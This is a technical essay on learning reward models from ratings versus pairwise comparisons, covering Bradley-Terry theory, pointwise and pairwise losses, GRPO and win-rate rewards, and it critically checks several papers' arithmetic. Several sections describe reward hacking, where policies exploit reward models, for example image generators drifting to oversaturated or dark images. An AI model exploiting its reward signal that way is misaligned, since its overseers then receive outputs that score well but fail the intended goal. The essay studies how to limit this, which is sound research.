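|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances between cities | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons gave a clearly better order in all three tasks. On squared error, which also counts the sizes of the gaps, only the distance task has a clear winner, because the margins the 2015 paper gives for the other two overlap. The information calculation would lead us to expect roughly this result, since a sign reveals order better than it reveals size.

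The distance result is also the least trustworthy. A Kendall's tau of 0.085 means that the order estimated from ratings got about 46% of pairs wrong. This matches the error rate from 2014 but is hard to reconcile with the 20% from 2015. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because a few wildly wrong estimates could distort the average of five people's estimates even if most individual orderings were right.

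### When raters bend the scale

The rating errors discussed so far average out with enough data. In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) study a bias that remains however much data is collected. In a contextual bandit, a learner sees a situation, such as a prompt, picks one action, such as an answer, and receives a reward. Here the learner must learn its policy from a fixed set of human judgments, and its error is the true reward it loses by not always picking the best answer.

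Older models of rating add an unknown constant to each answer's score. A large enough constant would make a bad answer always look best. Ji and colleagues find this unrealistic and assume instead that the average rating rises whenever the true reward rises. Under this assumption, raters may exaggerate some differences between answers and understate others, but their average ratings still put the answers in the right order.

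In the paper's main example, true rewards run from 0 to 1 and the average rating is the square of the true reward. Rewards of 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.64 and 0.81, so the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.17. Rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 become 0.01 and 0.04, so the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03. Ji and colleagues interpret this as the behavior of raters with strong opinions, who mark bad things even lower and good things even higher, but squaring a number between 0 and 1 never raises it.

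The paper shows that if the learner treats these ratings as rewards, its error can fall no faster than $n^{-1/4}$ in the worst case, where $n$ is the number of ratings. With $n$ comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model on the true rewards, the error falls about as fast as $n^{-1/2}$. At these rates, halving the error takes 4 times as many comparisons but 16 times as many ratings.

To see where the slow rate comes from, suppose A has a true reward of 0.1, B has 0, and single ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The average ratings approach 0.01 and 0. After 10,000 ratings of each answer, each average still has a standard error of 0.01, so the learner will often pick B and lose 0.1 in reward. If A's true reward were 0.05, its average rating would approach 0.0025, and the learner would need 160,000 ratings of each answer to be equally sure. With A's reward at 0.1, 10,000 unbiased comparisons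 would be enough to identify the better answer, because they would favor A about 52.5% of the time, with a standard error of half a percentage point.

This explanation assumes that ratings are equally noisy for every answer. In the paper's formula, the noise is also multiplied by the square of the true reward, so B would always be rated exactly 0 and A's ratings would vary very little. A learner that picked the answer with the higher average rating would then soon find the better one. The slow rate can still arise because the paper's algorithm subtracts a safety margin from each average and replaces negative results with 0, which can leave two weak answers tied. Ji and colleagues state that the result holds for any margin, which is hard to reconcile with this noise formula when the margin is zero. The slow rate is more convincing for ratings whose noise doesn't vanish near the bottom of the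 scale.

They also prove that a learner using ratings can fail however much data it has, if the data cover the poor answers too thinly and the noise sometimes produces extreme ratings. Their construction has $n^2$ possible answers and $n$ ratings. About half of the ratings go to the best answer. The rest are so spread out that, with probability at least 37%, no other answer gets more than one. A single rating inflated by noise can then make a poor answer look best, which is an extreme case of fitting label noise.

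The paper's guarantee for comparisons wouldn't rule out a failure in that situation either, because it weakens as the number of answers grows. Its error bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of prompt–answer combinations. With 100 combinations, rewards between 0 and 1, and the remaining constants set to 1, the bound falls below 1 only after about 50 billion comparisons. The contrast between $n^{-1/4}$ and $n^{-1/2}$ therefore applies as $n$ becomes large and doesn't show that comparisons work better with a dataset of realistic size.

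### If comparisons have the same bias

In these results, the raters distort the rewards while the judges who compare see them correctly. Ji and colleagues then remove this advantage by having the judges compare distorted rewards too. In the example, A and B then differ by 0.01 instead of 0.1, and A wins only 50.25% of the time.

When there are two answers and both methods have the same distortion, the theorem states that the ratio of ratings to comparisons needed to find the better answer is less than $0.25\,\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the rating noise. Ratings therefore need fewer samples whenever the variance is at most 4. A variance of 4 is very large for ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, because the standard deviation is twice the length of the scale.

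A direct calculation is less favorable to ratings but leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the average ratings are 0.1 apart and the learner must find the better answer with 95% probability. This takes about 1,080 comparisons, or about 1,080 ratings in total if the rating noise has a variance of 1, so the two methods break even at a variance near 1 instead of 4. But ratings limited to between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, and at that level about 270 ratings are enough.

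The reversal also depends on how noisy the comparisons are. Under the Bradley–Terry formula used here, with rewards between 0 and 1, the judge prefers the best possible answer to the worst only 73% of the time. Most people would surely do better. If we multiply the reward differences in the formula by five, the judge prefers the best answer 99.3% of the time, and about 43 comparisons are enough instead of 1,080, which is fewer samples than even the cleanest of these ratings require.

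Whether comparisons work better therefore depends on how people make mistakes. Ji and colleagues conclude that human comparisons probably contain less bias and noise, because methods that use them have succeeded in practice. That is a reasonable guess, but using it to explain the same success would be circular. It needs support from experiments that measure the errors directly. Theory about losses, the subject of *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), can't replace those measurements.

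### Can comparisons win without noisier ratings?

In some later theory, comparisons have an advantage even when ratings contain no random errors. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser attribute this to the coarseness of rating scales in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025). In their model, everyone agrees on the order of the items, and each person gives a thumbs up to every item above a personal threshold that the developer doesn't know. A person's ratings distinguish two items only if their threshold lies between them. The first person splits the items into two groups, and each later person can split one existing group in two.

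A complete ranking needs a threshold between every pair of neighboring items. The expected number of people needed to separate them all is infinite because some neighbors will be extremely close together. Even a nearly perfect ranking of $n$ items takes a number of people proportional to $n^2$, while sorting by exact comparisons takes a number of comparisons proportional to $n \log n$. For 100 items, the formula gives about 10,000 people to reduce the remaining uncertainty to roughly one swapped pair of neighbors, whereas sorting takes around 660 comparisons. A five-point scale gives each person four thresholds instead of one, which cuts the number of people to about 2,500. If the developer needs only a rough ranking, ratings require far fewer people. Placing items within a fixed number of positions of their true rank, on average, takes a number of people proportional to $n$.

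This model works without noisy ratings, but it assumes that people can compare any two items perfectly, however close they are. Most of the ratings are needed to separate close items, where real comparisons are least reliable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge facing a reward gap of 0.01 picks the better answer 50.25% of the time, and it takes about 40,000 comparisons to reduce the standard error to the size of the gap. Villemaud and colleagues expect their lower bound for ratings to still hold if people make mistakes, but the number of comparisons needed would rise too. They also note that Wang and Shah found in 2019 that ratings can do better than comparisons, though with continuous scales, which don't have the coarseness problem.

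*Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) gives a more extreme example. A learner estimates the center of a normal distribution from random draws, each labeled by whether its reward is positive. The reward is proportional to the draw's likelihood, which is always positive, so the labels are all the same and add no information. Comparisons of the same draws do add information, because the draw with the higher likelihood is the one nearer the center. If the judge prefers 1 to 3, the center must be below 2. Comparisons are again more useful because the ratings are too crude and the choices are exact. A chat product whose users gave every answer a thumbs up would have the same problem, but a finer rating scale could solve it.

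Developers can collect both ratings and comparisons. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) combine the two in *The Benefits of Diversity* by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item on the border between good and bad. They find that, for a fixed budget, collecting both can beat collecting either alone when the order of the best items matters most and the system concentrates its comparisons on those items. The information calculation may explain this result, because a comparison retains most of its information when two answers are close in quality and very little when they are far apart. A developer can therefore use cheap ratings to discard the weak answers and save comparisons for the strong ones.

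## Pairwise losses ignore what does not affect the choice

Comparisons may also help because a pairwise loss ignores how high ratings tend to be for a given prompt. A pointwise loss rewards a model for predicting this level, even though it doesn't affect which answer to that prompt a policy should choose. A pairwise loss removes it by subtraction, along with anything else the two answers share. This explanation applies even when every label is a rating, because a developer can train the model on the difference between two answers' ratings instead of on each rating.

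### Predicting ratings without learning to choose

Suppose the average rating of a prompt's answers varies between prompts with a variance of 4, because easy questions earn higher ratings than hard ones, while answers to the same prompt vary around their average with a variance of only 0.25. A model that predicts every prompt's average exactly, but gives all the answers to a prompt the same score, explains 4/4.25 of the variance in ratings, or 94%, and has a mean squared error of 0.25. It can't rank answers to the same prompt. Another model might predict every difference between those answers correctly but give every prompt the same average score. It always picks the better answer, although it explains only 6% of the variance and has a mean squared error of 4.

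Learning the baseline becomes a problem when a model explains it with features that also differ between answers to the same question. Suppose two answers to an easy question have 100 and 200 words and ratings of 8 and 8.5, while two answers to a hard question have 500 and 600 words and ratings of 4 and 4.5. The longer answer to each question is rated half a point higher. But a straight line fitted to all four ratings falls by 0.91 points per 100 words, because hard questions get long answers and low ratings. A model that scores answers by this line picks the worse answer to both questions. If we instead fit the differences between the two answers to each question, the slope is +0.5 points per 100 words and the model picks the better answers.

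The model learns the downward slope because it is too simple to separate length from difficulty. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this, so the mistake isn't a case of fitting label noise. A large language model reads the question as well as the answer, so with enough prompts it could learn both that hard questions get low ratings and that longer answers to them are better. But a dataset with 1,000 prompts and 8 answers to each contains 8,000 ratings and only 1,000 baselines. A flexible model could memorize those baselines and still mispredict the baselines of new prompts.

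### What subtraction costs

Subtracting one rating from another adds their independent noise, so a noise variance of 1 becomes 2. The variance of the true differences also doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5 in the example, so the ratio of signal to noise stays the same. But subtraction also discards information, because it reduces two ratings to one number. If the baseline is unknown, this information is mostly about the baseline, which we don't need. It can be valuable if there is no baseline or it is already known.

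*Pointwise or Pairwise*, a theoretical paper from September 2026, gives an example in which the information that pairwise losses ignore is very valuable. Suppose there is no baseline, and answers are either of a common kind worth $\theta$ points or of a rare kind worth $2\theta$. This pattern is built into the model, but $\theta$ has to be estimated. Every rating of a common answer is an estimate of $\theta$, which is also the gap between the two kinds. With a pairwise loss, only pairs that contain one answer of each kind give information about the gap. If 1% of answers are rare, about 2% of pairs are mixed in this way, and by my arithmetic the pairwise method needs about 100 times as many ratings to estimate the gap equally well.

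### When pairing provably helps

The paper compares the two losses on the same data, which consists of $N$ ratings of answers to $N_x$ prompts, with several answers per prompt. The pointwise method minimizes the squared error of each predicted rating. The pairwise method minimizes the squared error of each predicted difference, over all pairs of answers to the same prompt. Both then choose the answer with the highest predicted score, and the paper measures how much true reward this choice loses.

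The main assumption is that the true reward splits into two parts,

$$r(x,a) = f(x,a) + b(x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $a$ the answer. The baseline $b$ can be anything at all. The part that depends on the answer, $f$, has to be among the functions the model can learn. If the model also misjudges answers in ways that differ from one answer to the next, subtraction generally won't remove those errors.

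For a learner that selects one of $M$ candidate models, the paper proves upper bounds on the squared error of the predictions, after subtracting each prompt's average. Without the constants, they are

$$\text{pointwise:}\quad 2\varepsilon + \left(\frac{F^2+FR}{N_x}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right)\log\frac{M}{\delta},$$

$$\text{pairwise:}\quad \left(\frac{F^2}{N_x}+\frac{\sigma^2+FR}{N}\right)\log\frac{M}{\delta}.$$

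Here $\varepsilon$ is the squared error of the best candidate with unlimited data, $F$ is the largest score any candidate gives, $R$ is the largest rating, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

The pairwise bound has no $\varepsilon$. If none of the candidates can represent the baselines in the earlier example, $\varepsilon$ is at least 4, and the pointwise bound never falls below 8, however many ratings the learner has. An upper bound alone doesn't prove that the pointwise method does badly, so the paper also constructs a case in which the pointwise method loses reward with high probability and the pairwise method almost certainly loses none.

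The other improvement is that the pairwise bound divides $FR$ by the number of ratings instead of the number of prompts. Suppose there are 800 prompts, ratings go up to 10, scores go up to 1, and the noise variance is 1. Without $\varepsilon$ and the logarithm, the bound with two answers per prompt is 0.0144 for the pointwise method and 0.0081 for the pairwise one. With 64 answers per prompt, it is 0.0138 and 0.0015. But scores up to 1 are far too small to match ratings near 10. A model that can represent the ratings in full has an $F$ about as large as $R$ and an $\varepsilon$ of zero, so the pairwise bound is better only by a modest constant factor. The pairwise bound is therefore a much smaller improvement for a large reward model that can learn the baselines than for a simple one that can't.

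For linear models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, the paper finds that neither method always has the better bound. The pairwise method still avoids the error from baselines. The pointwise method can have less random error when the model fits the ratings correctly and the data include few comparisons of the answers that matter, as in the rare-answer example.

Turning accurate predictions into good choices also requires that the data cover every answer the learner might choose. If each of those answers has a 10% chance of appearing in the data, the reward lost is at most six times the root of the squared error. If the chance is one in a million, the factor is about 2,000. A particular long answer from a language model is usually much less likely than that, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for such answers, and the argument has to rely on experiments.

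### The paper's own experiments

A simulation controlled both the size of the baseline and how often the data contained useful comparisons. There were eight possible answers in two groups of four, and only the group affected the reward. The data favored one group on each prompt. Each learner had 200 prompts with 8 ratings each. The table gives the reward lost by the pointwise method minus the reward lost by the pairwise method, so positive numbers mean the pairwise method did better. Baseline sizes are relative to the typical size of the part of the reward that depends on the answer.

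| Share of answers from the neglected group | No baseline | Baseline 0.25 | Baseline 0.5 | Baseline 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.001 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| 10% | −0.001 | +0.003 | +0.016 | +0.198 |
| 50% | −0.000 | +0.000 | +0.000 | +0.005 |

When the neglected group supplies 2% or 10% of the answers, the pairwise method does almost as well as the pointwise method without a baseline, and much better when the baseline is large. In the bottom row both groups are equally common, so the baseline no longer biases the pointwise method, and the two methods do about equally well. In the top row the two groups never appear together, so the pairwise method can't learn which is better, and the pointwise method does much better even with a large baseline. A mixture of the two losses, chosen by how well it predicted differences on held-out prompts,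 did about as well as the better of the two methods, except when one group was missing.

Their experiment with language-model answers used 1,000 prompts, each with 1,000 answers from a small Llama model. Three existing reward models rated the answers. The learners were linear models that used the Llama model's internal representation of each answer, trained on 800 prompts and tested on the other 200. With 64 or more rated answers per prompt, the pairwise method lost significantly less reward under all three reward models. With 512, it lost 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% less.

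The setting of this result is very different from human preference data, which usually have two answers, or a handful, per prompt. The ratings also favor pairing, because a reward model always gives the same answer the same score, so subtracting one score from another doesn't double any random noise. In another test, on 100 mathematics problems, the pairwise method solved 16 problems to the other method's 15 with a linear model, and 13 to 10 with a small neural network. Those differences are too small to mean much.

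### Would subtracting the average do as well?

If the baseline is the problem, the obvious fix is to subtract each prompt's average rating and keep the pointwise loss. For squared error, something very close to this is identical to pairing. Write $e_j$ for the model's error on answer $j$ and $\bar e$ for its average error on the $n$ answers to that prompt. Then

$$\sum_{j<k}(e_j-e_k)^2 = n\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2.$$

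For example, if the errors are 2, 0 and 1, the squared differences between pairs add up to 6. The average error is 1, the squared deviations from it add up to 2, and three times 2 is 6. The right-hand side takes much less computation when there are many answers, since 512 answers make 130,816 pairs.

The identity subtracts the average from the model's predictions as well as from the ratings. In the example with four answers, subtracting only from the ratings leaves targets of −0.25 and +0.25 for each question. A line fitted to those targets rises by 0.03 points per 100 words instead of 0.5, because the 200-word answer still has a higher target than the 500-word one. The slope now has the right sign but is 17 times too small. With several features, each slope would shrink by a different amount, which could change the order of the answers. Subtracting the average from the predictions too restores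 the slope of 0.5.

So a developer who has ratings doesn't need pairs to get this benefit. But the identity doesn't hold for the Bradley–Terry loss, which isn't a squared error.

### Losses compared on similar data

Experiments that change the loss have long given mixed results. *Pointwise or Pairwise* reports that neither training on preferences nor regression on each clip's total reward was consistently better in the Atari experiments from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. It also reports that in ranking experiments from 2013, which loss did better depended on how the model measured similarity between items.

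It also cites two recent successes for training on pairs. In rStar-Math, a 2025 system in which small language models search for solutions to mathematics problems step by step, training the step evaluator on pairs gave more correct answers than regression on the estimated value of each step. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025) turned six datasets of listeners' ratings of speech quality into pairs, and training on pairs ordered the recordings more accurately than regression on scores did. This test suits the pairwise loss well because that loss trains a model to order pairs. The best type of model still got only about 80% of pairs right, and most of the errors were on recordings with very similar ratings.

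Search can also need the baseline. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) trained its evaluator with both squared error and a pairwise loss, and removing either one lowered performance. A search program often has to decide which of two partial solutions to continue. The two are like different prompts, and a loss that only compares next steps within each of them doesn't show which is more promising.

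The closest match to ordinary preference training is Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which collected both ratings and comparisons for the same prompts and answers. Annotators rated each answer on a five-point scale, then said which they preferred and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks where the model has to pick the better of two answers.

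| Training | Overall | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted by strength | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression first, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

RewardBench does not test baselines, so the pairwise loss should do better on it if the baseline argument is right. But plain Bradley–Terry training scored 1.5 points lower than regression. Multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, on a scale from 1 to 3, closed most of the gap. Regression may therefore have done better because ratings also record how far apart two answers are. The best result in the table came from using both losses, one after the other.

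This experiment changes the labels as well as the loss. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. The researchers also excluded pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference on average, which left 6,766 pairs for training. In early experiments, they had trained Bradley–Terry models on pairs made from the ratings, and they call the results "comparatively lackluster". That comparison comes closer to changing only the loss. The experiment also uses two answers per prompt and a very large model, and according to the theory, pairing should help least in that setting.

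### Getting the order right may be enough

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Sun, Shen and Ton question whether comparison labels need a pairwise loss. They argue that a reward model only has to be *order consistent*, meaning that it ranks answers in the same order as the true reward. Any such model picks the same best answer out of 500, whatever scores it assigns.

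An ordinary classifier can learn to predict from a single answer whether that answer won its comparison, and its output can then serve as the reward. This loss is pointwise but has no baseline problem. Each comparison adds one win and one loss to its prompt, so the labels average one half on every prompt, easy or hard. The baseline argument therefore counts against pointwise losses on raw ratings but has little force against pointwise losses in general.

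In more than 12,000 training runs, a reward model labeled the pairs of answers, making more mistakes on close pairs. The researchers then used each trained model to pick the best of 500 answers. Classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models with anywhere from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Bradley–Terry did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As the error rate rose toward 38%, the classifiers' performance fell less. We would expect the opposite if pairwise losses protected a model from fitting label noise.

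Order consistency is enough to pick the best of several answers, but a policy trained with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. Suppose the reference policy gives three answers equal probability and $\beta$ is 1. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the best policy gives the top answer a probability of 67%. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 have the same order, but they raise that probability to more than 99.9%.

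Sun and colleagues also had their simulated judge compare answers to different prompts, and this produced better reward models than comparing answers to the same prompt. That is a problem for the baseline argument, because comparisons across prompts reintroduce the baseline. The gain was largest when the two answers to each prompt were similar in quality. When the researchers paired the best of ten answers with the worst, comparing across prompts made little difference. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the full version of the same work, repeats the comparison on two more datasets and reports the same result.

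The variances from the earlier example suggest a reason. Two answers to the same prompt typically differ by about 0.7 points, and answers to different prompts by about 2.9. A judge who errs mostly on close pairs will therefore label pairs from different prompts far more accurately. Most of the larger gap comes from differences in the prompts' baselines, so the added accuracy helps only if the features that make an answer to one prompt better than an answer to another also separate answers to the same prompt. The judge in these experiments was a reward model that could put any two answers on one scale, which people might find much harder to do.

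### What the loss recovers when Bradley–Terry is false

The Bradley–Terry loss assumes that each answer has a single score, and that two answers' scores determine how often one beats the other. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that this assumption holds if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers come from two independent sources. An answer's reward is then the natural logarithm of its frequency among winners divided by its frequency among losers. For example, an answer three times as common among winners as among losers gets a reward of about 1.1. The assumption may fail when someone creates the winning answer by editing the losing one, because the two are no longer independent.

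When no set of scores fits the preferences exactly, training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, as measured by KL divergence. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so the best fit can change with the mix of pairs even when the judges' preferences stay the same. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives every answer the same score. If A and B make up 80% of the comparisons and the other two pairs 10% each, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last. That ranking contradicts the majority on two of the three pairs, although ranking A, B, C would contradict it on only one.

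More data doesn't eliminate the error from fitting a Bradley–Terry model to preferences that don't follow it. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences that follow the model and others that don't but have the same best-fitting scores. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached those best-fitting scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed the model, and from 10.2 to 6.6 when they didn't.

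The choice of pairs matters even when the model is true, because a model trained with a pairwise loss learns only from the differences between paired answers in its training data. The same researchers trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, tested them all on UltraFeedback, and measured how well the differences in each training set covered those in the test set. Two safety datasets covered the test differences poorly, and the models trained on them reached accuracies of 74% and 75%. SHP had the best coverage, and its model reached 78%. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own training data reached 82% with less coverage than SHP, which the researchers attribute to larger gaps between the rewards of the two answers in a pair.

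## Rewarding wins instead of scores

Comparisons can also replace scores later, when the policy is trained. Normally the policy's reward is the score the reward model gives its answer. A developer can instead reward the answer's *win rate*, the share of comparisons with other answers that it wins. The win rate can't exceed 100%, however much the reward model exaggerates the answer's score. Once an answer wins every comparison, a higher score adds nothing to the reward, which might limit reward overoptimization.

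*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) proposed this kind of training for reinforcement learning in general. The policy makes several attempts at a task, a preference model compares every pair of attempts, and each attempt's win rate becomes its reward. In a test where the researchers flipped some of the preferences, the method worked about as well as training with a reward model. It didn't need a reward model, but it wasn't clearly more resistant to noise.

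### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

More recent work on win rates builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of $G$ answers, and answer $i$ receives a reward $R_i$. GRPO then calculates the answer's *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

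Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The change is larger when the advantage is further from zero. Like PPO, GRPO limits the size of each update and can include a KL penalty.

GRPO is already unaffected by some kinds of reward inflation. If a reward model adds the same amount to every score in a group, or doubles every gap between scores, the policy update stays the same. For example, rewards of 2, 4 and 6 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do rewards of 102, 104 and 106, or of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

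### The argument from nearly equal scores

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, argue that dividing by the standard deviation leads image generators into reward hacking, another name for reward overoptimization. Reward models often give almost the same score to several images made from one prompt, so the standard deviation is tiny. Dividing by it turns trivial gaps between scores into large advantages, which Wang and colleagues call "illusory advantage". The policy then optimizes for noise and small biases in the reward model.

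The paper's method, Pref-GRPO, keeps the GRPO formula but replaces the scores with win rates. A preference model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. Win rates spread out between 0 and 1 even when the images are similar, so the standard deviation is much larger. According to the paper, this prevents the amplification.

This explanation fails on a simple example. Suppose four images have scores of 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 and 0.704. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If we rank the images by these scores, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The gaps between images and the standard deviation are both 333 times larger, so the advantages are the same.

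The paper shows that the gradient used to update the policy contains the factor $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. But this factor multiplies differences between scores, which shrink along with $\sigma$, so the average squared advantage in a group is always 1, whether the scores are far apart or nearly equal.

Wang and colleagues are right that GRPO gives a group with trivial gaps as much weight as a group with real ones. Win rates do this even before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, because the best of four nearly identical images wins all three of its comparisons, just like the best of four very different images. To give trivial gaps less weight, a developer would have to leave out the division or count close comparisons as ties.

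### Training an image generator on win rates

The method may still work, although the explanation is doubtful. Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, on 5,000 prompts with groups of eight images. In the baseline runs, the reward was the score from a model that rates one image at a time. With HPSv2 as that model, the reward kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually turned unnaturally dark. Pref-GRPO used a different model, UnifiedReward-Think, to pick the better image of each pair, and its images developed neither fault.

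In the most informative experiment, the researchers changed only the reward formula. They scored the images with UnifiedReward, as in the baseline, but then converted the scores into win rates by checking which image in each pair had the higher score. The ranking of the images stayed the same, but the drift toward dark images became much weaker.

The table compares this run with the others. UniGenBench, the paper's own benchmark, and GenEval both test whether images match their prompts. The aesthetic score comes from a model that was not used in training.

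| Reward during training | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward score | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward-Think | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO beats the UnifiedReward baseline by 5.84 points on UniGenBench, with gains of about 12 points on writing text in images and on logical reasoning. Converting scores to win rates accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84 points, and switching to UnifiedReward-Think accounts for the other 5.14. The switch may have helped because UnifiedReward-Think sees both images together or because it is a better judge, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

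The evidence that the dark drift weakened is a set of example images. The automatic measures would not have revealed the problem, because the policy trained on UnifiedReward scores beats the original generator on all of them even though its images turned dark. Training on HPSv2 also raised all four of the paper's image-quality measures while oversaturating the images, although the UniGenBench score fell to 58.77.

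In the UnifiedReward column, the policy trained on win rates ended with a higher average score than the policy trained to raise that score directly. We would expect it to have a lower score if win rates helped by making the policy optimize the reward model less strongly.

Wang and colleagues also tested Pref-GRPO with noisy comparisons by flipping each result with 10% probability. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the baseline. Random flips do limited damage because each image is in seven comparisons, and some of the errors cancel. A judge's bias toward dark images would not cancel, because it pushes all seven comparisons in the same direction.

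The extra comparisons add less time than one would expect from their number. With groups of eight, calculating the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3. With groups of sixteen, it took 22 seconds instead of 5.

### Why win rates could still help

If two sets of rewards rank the images the same way, their GRPO advantages can differ only because the rewards are spaced differently. Win rates are evenly spaced, so using them instead of scores changes the advantages most when one score is far from the others.

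Suppose a reward model gives seven ordinary images scores from 3.00 to 3.06 in steps of 0.01, and these small differences reflect real quality. An eighth image is unnaturally dark, and the model mistakenly gives it 3.40.

| Image | Score | Advantage from scores | Win rate | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark image | 3.40 | 2.62 | 1.00 | 1.53 |
| Best ordinary image | 3.06 | −0.13 | 0.86 | 1.09 |
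| Middle ordinary image | 3.03 | −0.37 | 0.43 | −0.22 |
| Worst ordinary image | 3.00 | −0.62 | 0.00 | −1.53 |

With scores, the policy learns to produce the dark image and avoid all the others, even the best one. With win rates, training still reinforces the dark image most, but it reinforces the best ordinary image almost as strongly. The gap between the advantages of the best and worst ordinary images also grows from 0.49 to 2.62, so the policy learns more from the difference between them.

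The effect increases with group size. In a group of 16, an answer with a single extreme score can get an advantage of 3.87, while the top-ranked answer gets only 1.63 with win rates. The maximum advantage with scores grows as $\sqrt{G-1}$, where $G$ is the group size, but with win rates it never exceeds 1.73.

Wang and colleagues argue that shrinking or clipping large advantages would only weaken the updates. In this example, win rates do more than clipping would, because capping the dark image's advantage at 1.53 would still leave the best ordinary image with an advantage of −0.13, and the policy would continue to avoid that ordinary image.

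Outliers are therefore a more plausible explanation for the weaker drift than small spread. The experiment with win rates from UnifiedReward is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because converting the scores changes all the gaps at once. Win rates remove errors in the size of a score but not in the order, so if the reward model consistently ranks darker images higher, the policy still has a reason to make darker images. Win rates also cap the reward for an answer that really is far better than the rest.

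### Models that see both answers

A developer needs a better judge to correct answers ranked in the wrong order. A model that sees two answers together might be one, since it can compare them directly. *ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a system that generates videos of rare traffic situations, such as a car spinning in place.

They built two reward models on the same frozen image-recognition network. One gives each picture of a vehicle its own score. The other receives the features of two pictures and predicts which is better. Swapping the pictures reverses its prediction exactly, so their order can't affect which one it prefers. The researchers created the training pairs automatically, without human judges. They generated each video with guidance for every frame, every second frame or every fourth, and labeled the picture with more guidance as the better one.

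The model that sees both pictures was right on 95% of test pairs and the scoring model on 91%, a substantial difference because it cuts the errors from 9% to 5%. But the scoring model had a handicap unrelated to seeing one picture at a time. Its scores run only from 0 to 1, so under the Bradley–Terry formula it can't give any preference a probability above 73%. Even on a pair with an obvious winner, the loss can't fall below 0.31, and training keeps pushing the scores toward the ends of the scale. A fairer baseline would use unbounded scores.

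The researchers then trained the video generator with each reward model on five traffic situations for 200 steps. In the example pictures, the vehicles look better with the pairwise reward, and the scoring reward sometimes leads to visible artifacts. The paper gives no numbers for this comparison, and the pairwise run used both a different reward model and win rates instead of scores. In the main experiment, a quality measure rises steadily during training, but it comes from the same pairwise model that supplies the reward, so it would rise even if the policy were exploiting that model.

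Zhang and colleagues count a win only when the model's confidence is above 85%, which helps with the problem of trivial gaps. If all sixteen videos in a group are about equally good, ordinary win rates would rank them by noise. With the threshold, no comparison counts as a win, so every video gets a win rate of 0. GRPO compares each reward with the group average, so equal rewards would not push the policy toward any of the videos.

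### Preferences that form a cycle

A model that takes both answers as input can also represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Scores can't, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must score higher than C. Cycles can arise even when every user is consistent. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A.

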